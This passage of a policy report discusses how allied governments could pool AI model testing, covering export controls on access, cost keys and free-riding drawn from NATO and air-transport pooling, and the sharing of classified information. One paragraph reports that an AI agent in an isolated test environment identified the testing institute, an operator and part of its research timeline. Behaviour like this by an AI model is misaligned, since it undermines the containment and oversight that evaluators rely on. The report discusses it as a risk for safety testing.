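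Washington has the most control over access to models, because it can forbid access altogether. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. The government is also a large customer. Gizmodo reports that earlier in 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

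These powers explain why a request was enough in September. Anthropic had lost the use of its best models for more than two weeks that summer because of a letter that arrived on a Friday afternoon. Refusing the next request for the sake of a British testing agreement would have been risky.

### Bargaining together

Allied governments could try to bargain jointly, get promises of access in writing, or test open-weight models instead. How much these would help depends on who is blocking access:

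| | A company declines | The White House asks companies to wait | Washington bans foreign access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bargaining with companies | Probably helps | Helps a little | Does not help |
| Joint bargaining with Washington | Does not help | Probably helps | Might win an exemption for testers |
| Written promise from a company | Helps | Helps a little | Does not help |
| Written promise from Washington | Does not help | Helps | Helps only if it covers export controls |
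| Open-weight testing | Works, but months late | Works, but months late | Works, but months late |

The allies can use the combined size of their markets to bargain jointly for access to models. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 750 million people between them, and no AI company would want to lose all of them as customers. These governments could require developers to submit a model to one of the pool's institutes before anyone can sell it in their countries.

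Carrying out the threat would also hurt the governments that made it. If a developer refused, their companies and hospitals would lose the best models while American competitors kept using them. Washington might also retaliate, since the American institute's mandate includes resisting foreign rules it considers burdensome. A narrower condition would be easier to enforce. Governments could agree to buy a model for their own public services only if one of the pool's institutes had tested it. Nobody else would lose access, and developers would have a commercial reason to ask Washington for permission to share.

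Britain has tried bargaining alone twice. In June it failed to persuade Washington to restore British access to commercial models during a security scare. In the autumn it apparently secured access for one government institute to test models before release. The second request was smaller and so probably easier to grant, which suggests that a group of allies might do best to ask first for access for a short list of named testers.

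Britain may not want to bargain as part of a group. It already has better access than its partners and could lose some of it by insisting that they get the same. Washington or a developer could also break up the group by offering early access to one member. Britain would have more reason to join if its institute kept the lead on hacking tests and the others asked only to send a few people to work alongside it. In return, Britain would have allies to speak up for it the next time it lost access.

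### Putting access in writing

A useful access agreement would be much more specific than Britain's memorandum with Anthropic. It should state which models it covers, how many days before release testers receive them, and whether testers can switch off the safeguards. It should also require companies to give notice before ending access and to let testers finish evaluations they have started.

The agreement should also require AISI, or any institute in the same position, to tell its partners at once when it loses access, so that governments relying on its testing do not learn from a newspaper that the testing has stopped. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from the Financial Times and about the White House request from Politico.

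An agreement with a company would help if the company changed its mind about giving access, for example because it was in a hurry to launch. It would not help against an export ban, because the company has to obey the law whatever it has signed. Similarly, in 2011 Germany's partners could not make it carry out flights that its parliament had not approved. The allies therefore also need a promise from the US government.

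The June executive order already mentions "other trusted partners" who receive a model after the US government. Allies could ask Washington to name their institutes among these partners and to set a maximum wait. For example, American agencies might have a model to themselves for ten days before allied testers join them. Washington and its allies could also agree in advance that an export ban on a model would not apply to these testers.

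A future administration could ignore such an agreement, and allies could not challenge it in court. But the agreement would still give allies access by default if nobody made a decision. In September, AISI had to wait for American officials to approve access. Under an agreement with a fixed time limit, it would get the model on the eleventh day unless someone in Washington took responsibility for blocking access.

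The companies might support this. OpenAI said in June that it wanted a repeatable process for future releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Neither company asked for guaranteed access for allies, but both could plan launches more easily if they knew who would test the model and when.

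### Falling back on open-weight models

The American pre-release review applies only to closed models, not open-weight ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), which cites Axios. A pool could therefore test open-weight models during any dispute with Washington.

The results would be somewhat out of date. AISI has found that the leading open models perform as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a closed model released in January could break into a certain kind of network, the pool could expect to see the same ability in an open model between May and August.

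For some purposes this delay hardly matters. Criminals can download an open model, remove its safeguards and use it without any company monitoring them, so governments need to know what these models can do. A new institute could also practise testing on open models before any developer trusted it with an unreleased one.

The delay matters most when governments want a warning. With early access to a closed model, they can learn what attackers will probably be able to download several months later and use that time to repair weak systems. A pool with access only to open models finds out at the same time as the attackers. Four to seven months is also a long delay when models improve so quickly.

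The four-to-seven-month estimate covers hacking, and the gap may differ for biological weapons or other risks. It also depends on companies continuing to release their best models openly. The Chinese company behind Kimi K3 could keep its next model closed, or its government could tell it to. The pool would then have to wait longer for an open model worth testing.

Governments can also pay to use the public versions of closed models. Testing these versions shows how well the safeguards work for ordinary users, but it can miss dangerous capabilities, because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to carry one out. This option also excludes models like Mythos 5.1, which are never released to the public.

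AISI could also do more work that does not need early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it set standards for testing AI used in critical infrastructure and help private British testing firms grow. This would keep skilled testers busy during a dispute, but it would not show ministers what the next American model can do.

### Whether to include Washington

The United States has security reasons for testing models before Britain does. A model that is good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and the government wants to use that time to protect American power grids and banks. Each additional tester could also leak what the model found. American agencies can check a model against classified information that they could not share with Britain. The White House asked the companies to delay British testing but did not forbid it.

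These are good reasons for American agencies to start early, but weaker reasons to make Britain wait until they finish. The two governments tested models at the same time in 2024, and both worked on Fable 5 before its launch. When AISI has to wait, a company may also release its model with weaknesses that British testers would have found, as they did with GPT-5, and Americans would be among the first people exposed to them.

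A pool without the United States would have no reliable access to most of the best closed models. Their developers are American, and the June directive showed that the US government can cut off every foreigner's access within hours. American membership would not remove that power, but officials who worked with allied testers every week would probably be slower to use it against them.

Membership could also give Washington too much influence. If the pool needed American approval for each test or publication, the United States could delay findings that embarrassed its companies. Gizmodo reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who told the American institute to stop publishing its reports. The institute still published its assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, but allies should not assume they will always be able to read American results.

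The safest arrangement is a pool that can operate without the United States but invites it to join individual tests, much as governments join individual projects at OCCAR. The allies would write their own tests, practise on open-weight models and negotiate separately with the United States for access to closed ones. If the United States withdrew from a test, the others would lose access to that model but keep their staff, tools and working methods.

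The United States would have reasons to take part. Allied institutes can test models in languages that few American testers speak, and a second team can show when a result is uncertain, as happened with the hacking tests of 2024. The United States also wants to know what Chinese models can do, and the allies can help with that without needing anything from an American company.

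## Dividing the costs and limiting free-riding

Members of an AI testing pool would start with very unequal budgets. The British institute's published funding is about eight times that of its American counterpart, and other governments have announced smaller sums. The pool would therefore have to decide how much each member should pay and what to do about members that would rather let others pay.

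### What the institutes spend

The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year. The annual report of Britain's science department (DSIT, 2026) says the institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models.

The American centre has much less funding. Members of Congress wrote in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that it received $10 million of the $55 million Congress gave NIST for AI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's existing budget at $11 million and requests $27 million for the year that began in October 2026. Gates and Szakal (2026) put the request at $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*, written in June, before Congress had decided on it.

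Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, and Australia announced A$29.9 million for its own in late 2025.

| Institute | Published funding | Published staff | Why it is hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66m a year | More than 100 technical staff | Also pays for research on making AI safer |
| United States | $10–11m for 2026, $27–28m requested for 2027 | 34 new posts requested | Leaves out testing by intelligence and other agencies |
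| Canada | C$50m over five years | No comparable figure | A plan from 2024, not a record of spending |
| Australia | A$29.9m | No comparable figure | Money to set up a new institute |

The "eight times" figure in the first paragraph assumes about $1.30 to the pound. It exaggerates the real difference because the centre's budget does not include the work of the National Security Agency and other American bodies that have helped test models. The figures also omit AISI's priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of national computing facilities, which it lists separately from its annual funding.

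Staff numbers are no easier to compare, because Britain counts only technical staff. NIST reports 93 posts for its entire AI programme and no separate total for the centre.

British spending will also be hard to track. Computer Weekly reported that AISI would move from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so its costs will appear in different accounts. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the spending period. The money would nearly triple AISI's annual budget if spent in one year, but would increase it by less than half if spread evenly over four.

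The American request gives a rough idea of what more testing costs. With the extra $16 million, NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and 12 in 2029 instead of five. That is $4 million per additional report in 2027 and about $2.3 million in 2029, although some of the money would pay for other research. Most of the new scientists would earn between $144,000 and $169,000, which is low by AI company standards.

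A larger American budget might not help allies much. In November the Associated Press reported that the US centre for AI safety had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Why allies tend to pay too little

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) concluded in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that when a group of countries shares a benefit, the group will spend too little on it and the larger members will pay more than their proportional share.

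Their theory concerns public goods, which are benefits that one country can enjoy without leaving less for others and that the provider cannot easily withhold from anyone. Published test results, such as AISI's findings on Mythos Preview, fit this description well.

In a simple example of the theory, three states value G total units of testing at 60 ln G, 25 ln G and 15 ln G, in millions, and each unit costs 1 million. With the natural logarithm, ln, each additional unit is worth less than the one before, so going from 10 units to 20 is worth as much as going from 50 to 100. All three states can read every result, whoever paid for it.

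One more unit is worth 60/G to the first state, 25/G to the second and 15/G to the third. (These are the derivatives of the three formulas.) A state acting separately keeps buying until the next unit is worth only what it costs:

- First state: 60/G = 1, so it wants a total of 60.
- Second state: 25/G = 1, so it wants a total of 25.
- Third state: 15/G = 1, so it wants a total of 15.

The first state pays for 60 units, which gives the others more testing than they would have bought for themselves. Another unit would cost 1 million but be worth only about 0.42 million (25/60) to the second state and 0.25 million to the third, so neither pays anything.

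No other division would last. If the second state bought 25 units and the others bought none, one more unit would be worth 60/25, or 2.4 million, to the first state. The first state would start buying, and the second could soon stop.

If the three states decide together, they count what each unit is worth to all of them and should buy until 60/G + 25/G + 15/G = 1, or G = 100. The 40 additional units cost 40 million and are worth 100 × ln(100/60), or about 51.1 million. If the states act separately, they miss a combined gain of about 11.1 million, and the first state pays the whole bill while getting only 60% of the value.

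### Adding a benefit for contributors

Smaller states have more reason to pay if paying gets them something that non-payers don't get. Suppose each state also gains 0.8 million from each of the first 10 units it buys, because its own staff learn to test models and can ask about its own hospitals and power grid.

With a total of 60 units, the second state's contribution is now worth 25/60 + 0.8, or about 1.22 million per unit, and the third state's is worth 15/60 + 0.8, or 1.05 million. Both amounts are more than the cost, so each state buys 10 units, then stops because the additional benefit has run out.

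The first state still wants a total of 60, so it cuts its purchase to 40. The additional benefit it receives doesn't change this, because that benefit covers only the state's first 10 units. The three states now pay 40, 10 and 10, which is much fairer, but they do no more testing than before. To get more testing, the members would have to agree that the largest contributor will not cut its spending as others join.

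Benefits of this kind may help explain why Britain's testing institute has a larger published budget than the American one, even though the American economy is several times the size of Britain's. Britain's spending has brought it early access to models and a leading role in the Network, which it would not have gained by reading other countries' reports. American agencies also have less need for a well-funded institute because they can more easily get access to American models without one.

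### The evidence from NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on defence spending by 14 NATO members in 1964. They ranked the countries by national income and by the share of that income they spent on defence. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The United States spent 9% of its income on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7%.

Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but spent 7.7%, the second-highest share. At the time it was fighting to keep its African colonies, which mattered to the Portuguese government but did little to protect Norway or Belgium.

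Later economists gave such national benefits more weight in the theory. In *Burden Sharing, Strategy, and the Design of NATO*, Todd Sandler and John Forbes (1980) found that the link between a member's size and its defence effort weakened after the mid-1960s. NATO had begun to rely less on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which protected every member, and more on conventional forces. A tank division in Germany protects Germany more than Portugal, so each government had more reason to pay for its own forces.

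The pattern partly returned after NATO took in many smaller countries. Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu (2014) found in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010* that large, rich allies again carried a disproportionate share of the burden in the later years of that period.

Other researchers have found that size is a poor guide to who free-rides. In *Free-riding in Alliances* (2015), Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer examined how allies' spending responded to changes in American and Soviet spending, and concluded that allies did free-ride, but smaller ones no more than others. In *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (2021), Joshua Alley studied many alliances besides NATO and found little support for the prediction that larger members make a greater effort.

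In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Justin George and Sandler's *NATO Defense Demand, Free Riding, and the Russo-Ukrainian War in 2022* again found signs of free-riding in how allies had responded to one another's spending since the Cold War.

But spending since the invasion has not followed size closely. NATO's estimates for 2025 put Poland at about 4.5% of national income, Lithuania at 4%, Latvia at 3.7% and Estonia at 3.4%. The United States spent 3.2%, Germany 2.4%, and Italy and Spain about 2%. The three Baltic states are among NATO's smallest members, but they border Russia, and their own armies would be the first to defend them.

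This is good evidence that governments pay when they feel directly threatened and when their spending protects them in particular. It does not show that free-riding has ended, since Spain might well spend more if it had no allies.

AI test results are closer to a pure public good than an army is, because they are easy to copy. Free-riding in an AI testing pool could therefore be worse than in NATO, unless each member also gets some benefit that it doesn't share with the others.

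### How air forces share flying hours

European air forces have three arrangements for sharing flights that make free-riding difficult. In each, a country gets flights in return for aircraft, money or flights of its own.

ATARES is a cashless exchange of air transport, refuelling and other services among 28 European and NATO countries, including all seven members of the European Air Transport Command (EATC). According to EATC, the unit of exchange is the cost of one flying hour in a C-130 or C-160, two older transport aircraft. If an hour in a larger aircraft costs three times as much, it counts as three units.

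According to EATC's *ATARES balancing*, a country should give the group as a whole as many standard hours as it receives. It does not have to repay the partner that helped it, so Belgium can fly for France, for example, and France can then fly for the Netherlands. EATC's members exchanged 3,714 standard hours in 2012. Countries that find ATARES unsuitable can sometimes pay cash or use a separate servicing agreement with the United States, according to *Air Transport*, a guide from MCCE, the Eindhoven centre that matches requests with spare aircraft.

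Countries don't buy ATARES hours in advance, so they have no unused hours to lose. A country that gives more than it takes has a credit with the group, but it can use that credit only when another member has a suitable aircraft to spare.

The Strategic Airlift Capability requires a firmer commitment. Its 12 members jointly operate three large C-17 transport aircraft from Pápa in Hungary. Each member has a fixed share of the flying hours and pays for the aircraft and their upkeep in proportion. A member that needs fewer hours than planned can pass some to another member, but it has already committed to the fixed costs.

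The multinational tanker fleet works similarly, but members choose how many hours to buy each year and the fleet can grow to meet demand. NATO owns the aircraft and its procurement agency manages them, according to AviationPros' *AirTanker Awarded Support Services Contract to Multinational MRTT Fleet*. The six members that paid for the first nine aircraft bought 9,900 hours a year, or 1,100 per aircraft.

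| Country | C-17 hours a year, founding shares | Tanker hours a year, first nine aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,000 (31.6%) | – |
| Sweden | 550 (17.4%) | – |
| Netherlands | 500 (15.8%) | 2,000 (20.2%) |
| Norway | 400 (12.6%) | 100 (1.0%) |
| Romania | 200 (6.3%) | – |
| Poland | 150 (4.7%) | – |
| Finland | 100 (3.2%) | – |
| Bulgaria | 65 (2.1%) | – |
| Slovenia | 60 (1.9%) | – |
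| Hungary | 50 (1.6%) | – |
| Estonia | 45 (1.4%) | – |
| Lithuania | 45 (1.4%) | – |
| Germany | – | 5,500 (55.6%) |
| Luxembourg | – | 1,200 (12.1%) |
| Belgium | – | 1,000 (10.1%) |
| Czech Republic | – | 100 (1.0%) |

Luxembourg first bought 200 tanker hours and raised this to 1,200 in 2020, which covered most of an additional aircraft's capacity. Denmark and Sweden joined in 2025. Aviation Week's *NATO Aerial Refueling Unit Declared Fully Operational* lists Finland as joining too, but the announcements at the time named only Denmark and Sweden. Three more aircraft are due to join the nine in service.

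Members of the tanker fleet can also use their hours to help countries outside it. EATC gives the example of a tanker from the fleet refuelling fighters from Spain, a non-member, on behalf of the Netherlands as part of ATARES. This exchange lets the Netherlands trade tanker time it does not need for the right to use other countries' aircraft.

The C-17 shares differ greatly from what the theory of public goods would predict. When the programme began, the United States had more than three-quarters of the members' combined national income but took less than a third of the hours. The smaller countries paid because a country without hours does not get a flight. The United States also needed the shared aircraft less, since it has a large C-17 fleet of its own.

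An AI testing pool could sell its testers' time, even though it cannot easily sell published results. A member that paid for 5% of a team's time could decide what the team worked on for about two and a half weeks a year. It might ask for tests in its own language or tests of the software its hospitals use. Members should be able to trade their weeks, because an important model may be released when one government has used up its time and another has no urgent questions.

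### Splitting a bill of 100

A cost key is the formula that sets each member's share of a common bill. The three states in the earlier example could use any of several keys to split the cost of the 100 units that would be best for them together. In this example, the first state has 60% of their combined national income, the second 30% and the third 10%. They request 40%, 35% and 25% of the tests, respectively, because the first state has good testers at home and relies less on the pool.

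The table gives each state's payment in millions. The figure in brackets is the state's gain or loss compared with all three acting separately, where the first state buys 60 units and the others use the results for free.

| Cost key | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3 (+57.3) | 33.3 (−20.6) | 33.3 (−25.7) |
| National income | 60 (+30.7) | 30 (−17.2) | 10 (−2.3) |
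| Use | 40 (+50.7) | 35 (−22.2) | 25 (−17.3) |
| Value received | 60 (+30.7) | 25 (−12.2) | 15 (−7.3) |

The states get 60%, 25% and 15% of the value, so with equal shares the third state would pay more than twice its share of the benefit. Dividing costs by income comes closest to matching value here, with errors of 5 million for the two smaller states. If costs are divided by use, the first state pays far too little, because it also benefits from tests that the others request.

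The two smaller states lose under every cost-sharing key, even the one that matches each state's share exactly to the value it receives. Going from 60 units to 100 is worth 12.8 million to the second state and 7.7 million to the third, and neither would willingly pay more than that if it can get the first 60 units for free.

The states could instead divide only the cost of the additional work, with the first still paying for its 60 units and all three splitting the other 40. Under the income key, they would pay 24, 12 and 4 million for the additional work and be better off by 6.7, 0.8 and 3.7 million, respectively. Under equal shares or the use key, both smaller states would still lose. Income is therefore the only one of the three practical keys that all three states could accept in this example, though different assumptions could change that.

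The first state would pay 84% of the total for 60% of the value, and it might well object. The agreement would also need enforcement, because if the second state stopped paying its 12 million and the pool did 12 fewer units of testing, that state would lose only about 3.2 million in value.

Income is a practical basis for dividing costs because governments can look it up. No government can prove how much it values testing, and each would have a reason to understate that value. Use is also easy to measure, but charging for each test could discourage a member from requesting one that would have warned everybody.

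NATO members bargain over their shares of the common budget, even though the formula is based on national income. The United States and Germany each paid just under 16% in 2024 and 2025, although the United States has about half of the allies' combined income. An AI pool that included the United States would probably need a similar cap on its share, since a member that pays half the costs is likely to expect half the control. Members should also avoid demanding posts or contracts in proportion to their payments, because such demands could lead to disputes over the division of work like those that damaged the Future Combat Air System.

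### Paying with staff or computing power

Some governments would find it easier to lend people than to send money abroad. A pool could copy ATARES and count contributions in standard weeks of an experienced tester's time. A week from a specialist in short supply, such as a biologist who can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, might count as two.

Testers' time is harder to value than aircraft hours. Air forces know roughly what an hour in each type of aircraft costs, but two testers with the same job title may differ greatly in how much ability they can draw out of a model. A government might also keep its best people at home and send beginners, who would take up the lead institute's time. The pool could have each new tester start on an open-weight model, and count their weeks in full toward their government's contribution only once they can work without close supervision.

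Lending staff has an advantage over paying cash because the people come home knowing how to test models. The smaller states in the earlier example contributed because they got this kind of benefit. Lending staff also lets a government with little money contribute something its partners lack. Kenya, for example, could check answers in Kiswahili.

Computing power is becoming a larger part of the cost of testing. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, one attempt that used AISI's full limit of 100 million tokens would cost $1,000. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $1 million, enough to pay the salaries of six or seven of the scientists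 NIST wants to hire.

A government's own computers are of little use for testing closed models, so a pool that tests many closed models needs money or credits to pay their developers. The price of computing power also changes quickly, so the pool should value it at the market price when it is used.

Companies sometimes provide credits. The UK government announced a research fund, the Alignment Project, with up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon's cloud business. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for a new biosecurity laboratory, twice what the government is spending on it. That laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, so the credits create less of a conflict of interest than they would for a body that judges the two companies' models. A testing pool that relied on developers' credits might hesitate to publish an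 embarrassing result, or be unable to repeat a test if the credits stopped.

Every member should pay at least some cash, because the pool needs money for developers' fees, software upkeep and a small joint staff, and testers lent by members cannot cover these expenses.

### Giving contributors better access

A pool could also reward paying members by giving them more of its results. Governments already treat partners differently, though for security reasons rather than payment. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to parliament, British minister Lloyd (2026) says that AISI works "particularly closely" with Britain's security partners on AI capabilities that affect national security.

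In the three-state example, restricting results to those who pay would remove the reason to free-ride. A state outside the pool would have to do its own testing, so the three would buy 60, 25 and 15 units separately. Together they would spend 100 million, the same as the best joint programme, but each would see only its own results. Every state would be better off joining the pool under any of the cost keys in the table. Even the third state, which does worst under equal shares, would gain about 10 million.

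The objection is that withholding safety findings harms everyone. Withholding them is clearly wasteful. If the first two states ran the 100 units themselves and excluded the third, the third would be 43.5 million worse off than if it could read the results for free, and the other two would gain nothing directly from its loss.

Withholding warnings from members that have not paid may also harm those that have. In 2017 attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread to companies around the world, costing the Danish shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. If a pool warned only paying members that a new model could exploit a common hospital system, attackers could start in a country that had not paid and reach the others from there. A dangerous pathogen would also spread beyond the country that missed the warning.

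A threat to cut off allies that don't pay would not be very credible. Ministers are unlikely to leave a neighbour's hospitals unprotected over an unpaid bill, and the neighbour's finance ministry knows this.

The objection is convincing for warnings, but much weaker for services. A government that cannot direct the testers for two weeks loses something useful without putting its partners at much greater risk. A pool could divide its work along these lines:

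| Available to every government | Reserved for contributors |
|---|---|
| Urgent warnings and advice on repairs | Choosing some of the tests |
| A summary of each dangerous capability found | Tests of a country's own systems or in its own language |
| Basic testing methods and software | Places for staff on the testing team |
| | Early drafts and help interpreting the results |

Paying should not be enough to get secret test material, since whether a government can be trusted with it is a separate question. The pool could waive the fee for governments that cannot afford much, or accept a few weeks of useful work instead. The reserved services would then encourage rich governments to contribute without shutting out poor ones.

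These services would make much difference only if they were worth most of what the smaller states paid. When the total is 60 units, another unit of testing is worth 0.42 million to the second state and 0.25 million to the third. Services would have to add at least 0.58 million for the second state and 0.75 million for the third before either would choose to pay for that unit. At 100 units, these amounts rise to 0.75 million and 0.85 million, because further testing adds less. A newsletter and a seat on a committee would not be enough. The smaller states would need services such as trained staff who return home able to test models and a thorough examination of the systems they worry about most.

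## Sharing sensitive information safely

The services that might persuade smaller governments to pay, such as early drafts and tests of their own hospitals' software, all involve information that someone could misuse. A joint evaluation brings together a company's product, several governments' tests and sometimes intelligence about weapons, and a leak of each would harm different people.

### What a joint evaluation can leak

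| What leaks | Who is harmed | How long the harm lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | The developer, and the victims of anyone who removes the safeguards | Until models of similar ability are freely available |
| Trade secrets, such as a training method or launch date | The developer, and the institute if companies stop cooperating with it | Years for a training method, weeks for a launch date |
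| Test questions | Every government that relies on the test | For as long as the test would have been useful |
| Unrepaired weaknesses in software or in a model's safeguards | Users of the software, and people whom attackers target with the model | Until someone repairs them |
| Classified knowledge of weapons | The public, the government that supplied it, and its informants | Often decades |

A pool can mostly avoid holding model parameters by testing closed models on the developer's machines. But the test questions must then be readable on those machines, and they could end up in a later model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leakage in about half of 31 models. A model that has seen the answers to a hacking test looks more dangerous than it is. Leakage from a safeguards test is worse, because a model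 that has learned to refuse the exact questions looks safer than it is.

The model under test can also leak information. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite its initial precautions, an AI agent in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In a joint test, an agent with a route to the internet could reveal which governments were taking part and what they were worried about.

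Each additional institute that holds a secret makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking a test set in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with three institutes (1 − 0.98³) and about 18% with ten. The real figures are unknown, but the growing risk is a good reason to share with the whole pool only what all its members need.

### Clearances, originator control and the Five Eyes

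Allies already have ways to share secrets. Before someone can read highly classified documents, their government investigates their finances, contacts and past, often for months. Governments can agree to accept one another's security clearances and to protect one another's documents to a common standard. Even a cleared person needs a work-related reason to see a particular document.

Security clearances could be awkward for AI institutes, which recruit from universities and AI companies, where many of the best people are foreign citizens. Some institutes are also based in research centres that probably do little classified work. A pool that required a high clearance for every task would lose testers it would struggle to replace.

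Originator control is the rule that a recipient may pass on information only with the consent of whoever supplied it. If Britain gives France a classified report on how a model could help someone make a nerve agent, France has to ask Britain before showing it to Germany. Britain can then share the report without worrying about where it will end up. But a report based on secrets from five governments needs consent from all five before anyone else can read it. In AI testing, the developer is often an originator too, because it supplied the model on condition that the results stay confidential.

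A government cannot always keep a promise to protect a partner's information. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. Ministers had argued that publication would damage intelligence sharing with the United States. An important reason for the ruling was that an American court had already made similar information public. The US government still objected, and Parliament restricted such disclosures in 2013. Members of an AI pool should tell one another in advance which of their courts or information laws could force them to publish a partner's results.

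The closest existing group is the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. It grew out of a 1946 signals intelligence agreement between Britain and the United States. Its members have secure networks, common rules for marking documents and long experience of working in one another's agencies. Britain and Canada plan to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

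A pool could use these channels from its first day, but only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes, which excludes France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU. Membership does not guarantee equal treatment either. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to let American agencies test new models before Britain did.

The rules for nuclear weapons information are even stricter. In 1946 Congress stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb, and the two countries resumed sharing them only under a 1958 agreement. American weapons laboratories could therefore probably share a test based on warhead design with Britain, but not with most other allies in a pool.

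### Why the EU and NATO cannot share everything

The EU and NATO have had an agreement on exchanging classified information since March 2003, but it does not cover every EU member. NATO shares such information only with EU states that belong to the alliance, or that have joined its Partnership for Peace and signed a security agreement with it. Cyprus, which joined the EU in 2004, meets neither condition.

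Turkey does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus and has kept troops in the north of the island since 1974. NATO decides by consensus, so Turkey can keep Cyprus out of the partnership. Cyprus has responded by blocking closer links between Turkey and EU defence bodies, including the European Defence Agency. As a result, formal meetings of ambassadors from all the members of both organisations can cover little except the EU's peacekeeping operation in Bosnia, which relies on NATO planning. Officials get around this with informal meetings and unclassified papers, but these work poorly when the important details are secret.

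The dispute could easily affect an AI pool, even though it has nothing to do with AI. The EU AI Office works for all 27 member states. If a pool sent its findings through NATO's classified systems, the office could not simply receive them, even though it might need them to enforce the AI Act. The pool would do better to stay outside NATO and the EU and write an unclassified version of each finding from the start. Governments could then exchange the secret details through bilateral agreements.

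### Satellite imagery as a working example

European governments have shared images from spy satellites for about 30 years while keeping control of the satellites. France launched Helios 1A in 1995 with Italy and Spain, which paid about 14% and 7% of the cost and received corresponding shares of the satellite's capacity. Each country could order its own images without showing them to the others.

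Later arrangements relied on swaps. France agreed to exchange images with Italy in 2001 and with Germany in 2002. Helios took optical images, which need daylight and a clear sky, while German and Italian satellites used radar, which works at night and through cloud. Each country got a kind of image it could not produce itself, without having to hand over a satellite or reveal everything it was looking at.

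A more ambitious plan, called MUSIS, was less successful. Six countries intended to build a common ground system for their next satellites, but only France and Italy went ahead with a link between their systems. As with the fighter aircraft, governments found it easier to exchange what they already had than to design something together.

Governments without spy satellites can get analysis from the EU Satellite Centre near Madrid, which dates from 1992. Its analysts write reports for the EU and its members using commercial images and some from member states. A government that supplies an image decides how widely the centre may share it, so many readers see the analysis but not the image itself.

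A government that receives an analysis without the original material has to trust the sender more, but even the original may not settle an argument. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council satellite photographs of an Iraqi munitions depot as evidence that Iraq was hiding chemical weapons. Nine days later the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, whose team knew the site, replied that the photographs were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine.

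An AI pool could copy these arrangements quite closely. An institute with a good private biology test could run it for a partner, and the partner could run its own hacking test in return. Each would keep its questions private and share the results, with log extracts where possible. Most members would receive a written analysis, as they do from the Satellite Centre. At least two institutes should see the full logs of any alarming result, because one team might mistake a model's lucky guess for real skill, much as an analyst can mistake an ordinary truck for a decontamination vehicle.

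The swaps worked because each side had something the other wanted. A new institute with no tests to exchange would probably need to contribute staff or money until it had built its own.

### How American export rules slowed AUKUS

Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Pillar 1 will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar 2 covers shared work on technologies such as AI, quantum computing and undersea drones. All three countries belong to the Five Eyes and could already exchange secret intelligence, but American arms export rules made it hard for their engineers to work together.

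The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover technical information as well as weapons. An American company generally needed a licence to send a controlled design to a British partner, and the British partner needed further permission to pass it to an Australian one. Explaining the design to a foreign engineer at a meeting in the United States could also count as an export.

In December 2023 Congress told the State Department to exempt Britain and Australia from export controls once it had certified that their own controls were comparable to America's. In April 2024 the department updated Congress but did not yet certify them (Harris, 2024, *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?*). It certified them that August. The exemption took effect on 1 September 2024 (Export Compliance Daily, 2024, *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense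 Trade*), almost three years after the partnership was announced. Australia had meanwhile tightened its own rules on giving sensitive technology to other foreigners, so the changes eased trade among the three countries but made some trade with countries outside the group harder.

The exemption lets approved users in the three countries exchange most items on the American munitions list without a licence, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Items on a separate list of excluded technologies still need one, and the State Department must decide on these licences for Australia, Britain and Canada within 30 to 45 days where practicable. The department also made it easier to give classified items to British and Australian citizens who hold a second nationality.

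A final rule that took effect on 30 December 2025 added an exemption for moving equipment between countries to support the three partners' forces on site. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover excluded technologies or sales large enough to require notice to Congress. Advisers disagree about whether the rule changed the list of excluded technologies. KPMG (2025) says it updated the list, while Hogan Lovells says it left the list unchanged, with a promise of annual reviews for the first five years. The Hogan Lovells account is more specific and probably right.

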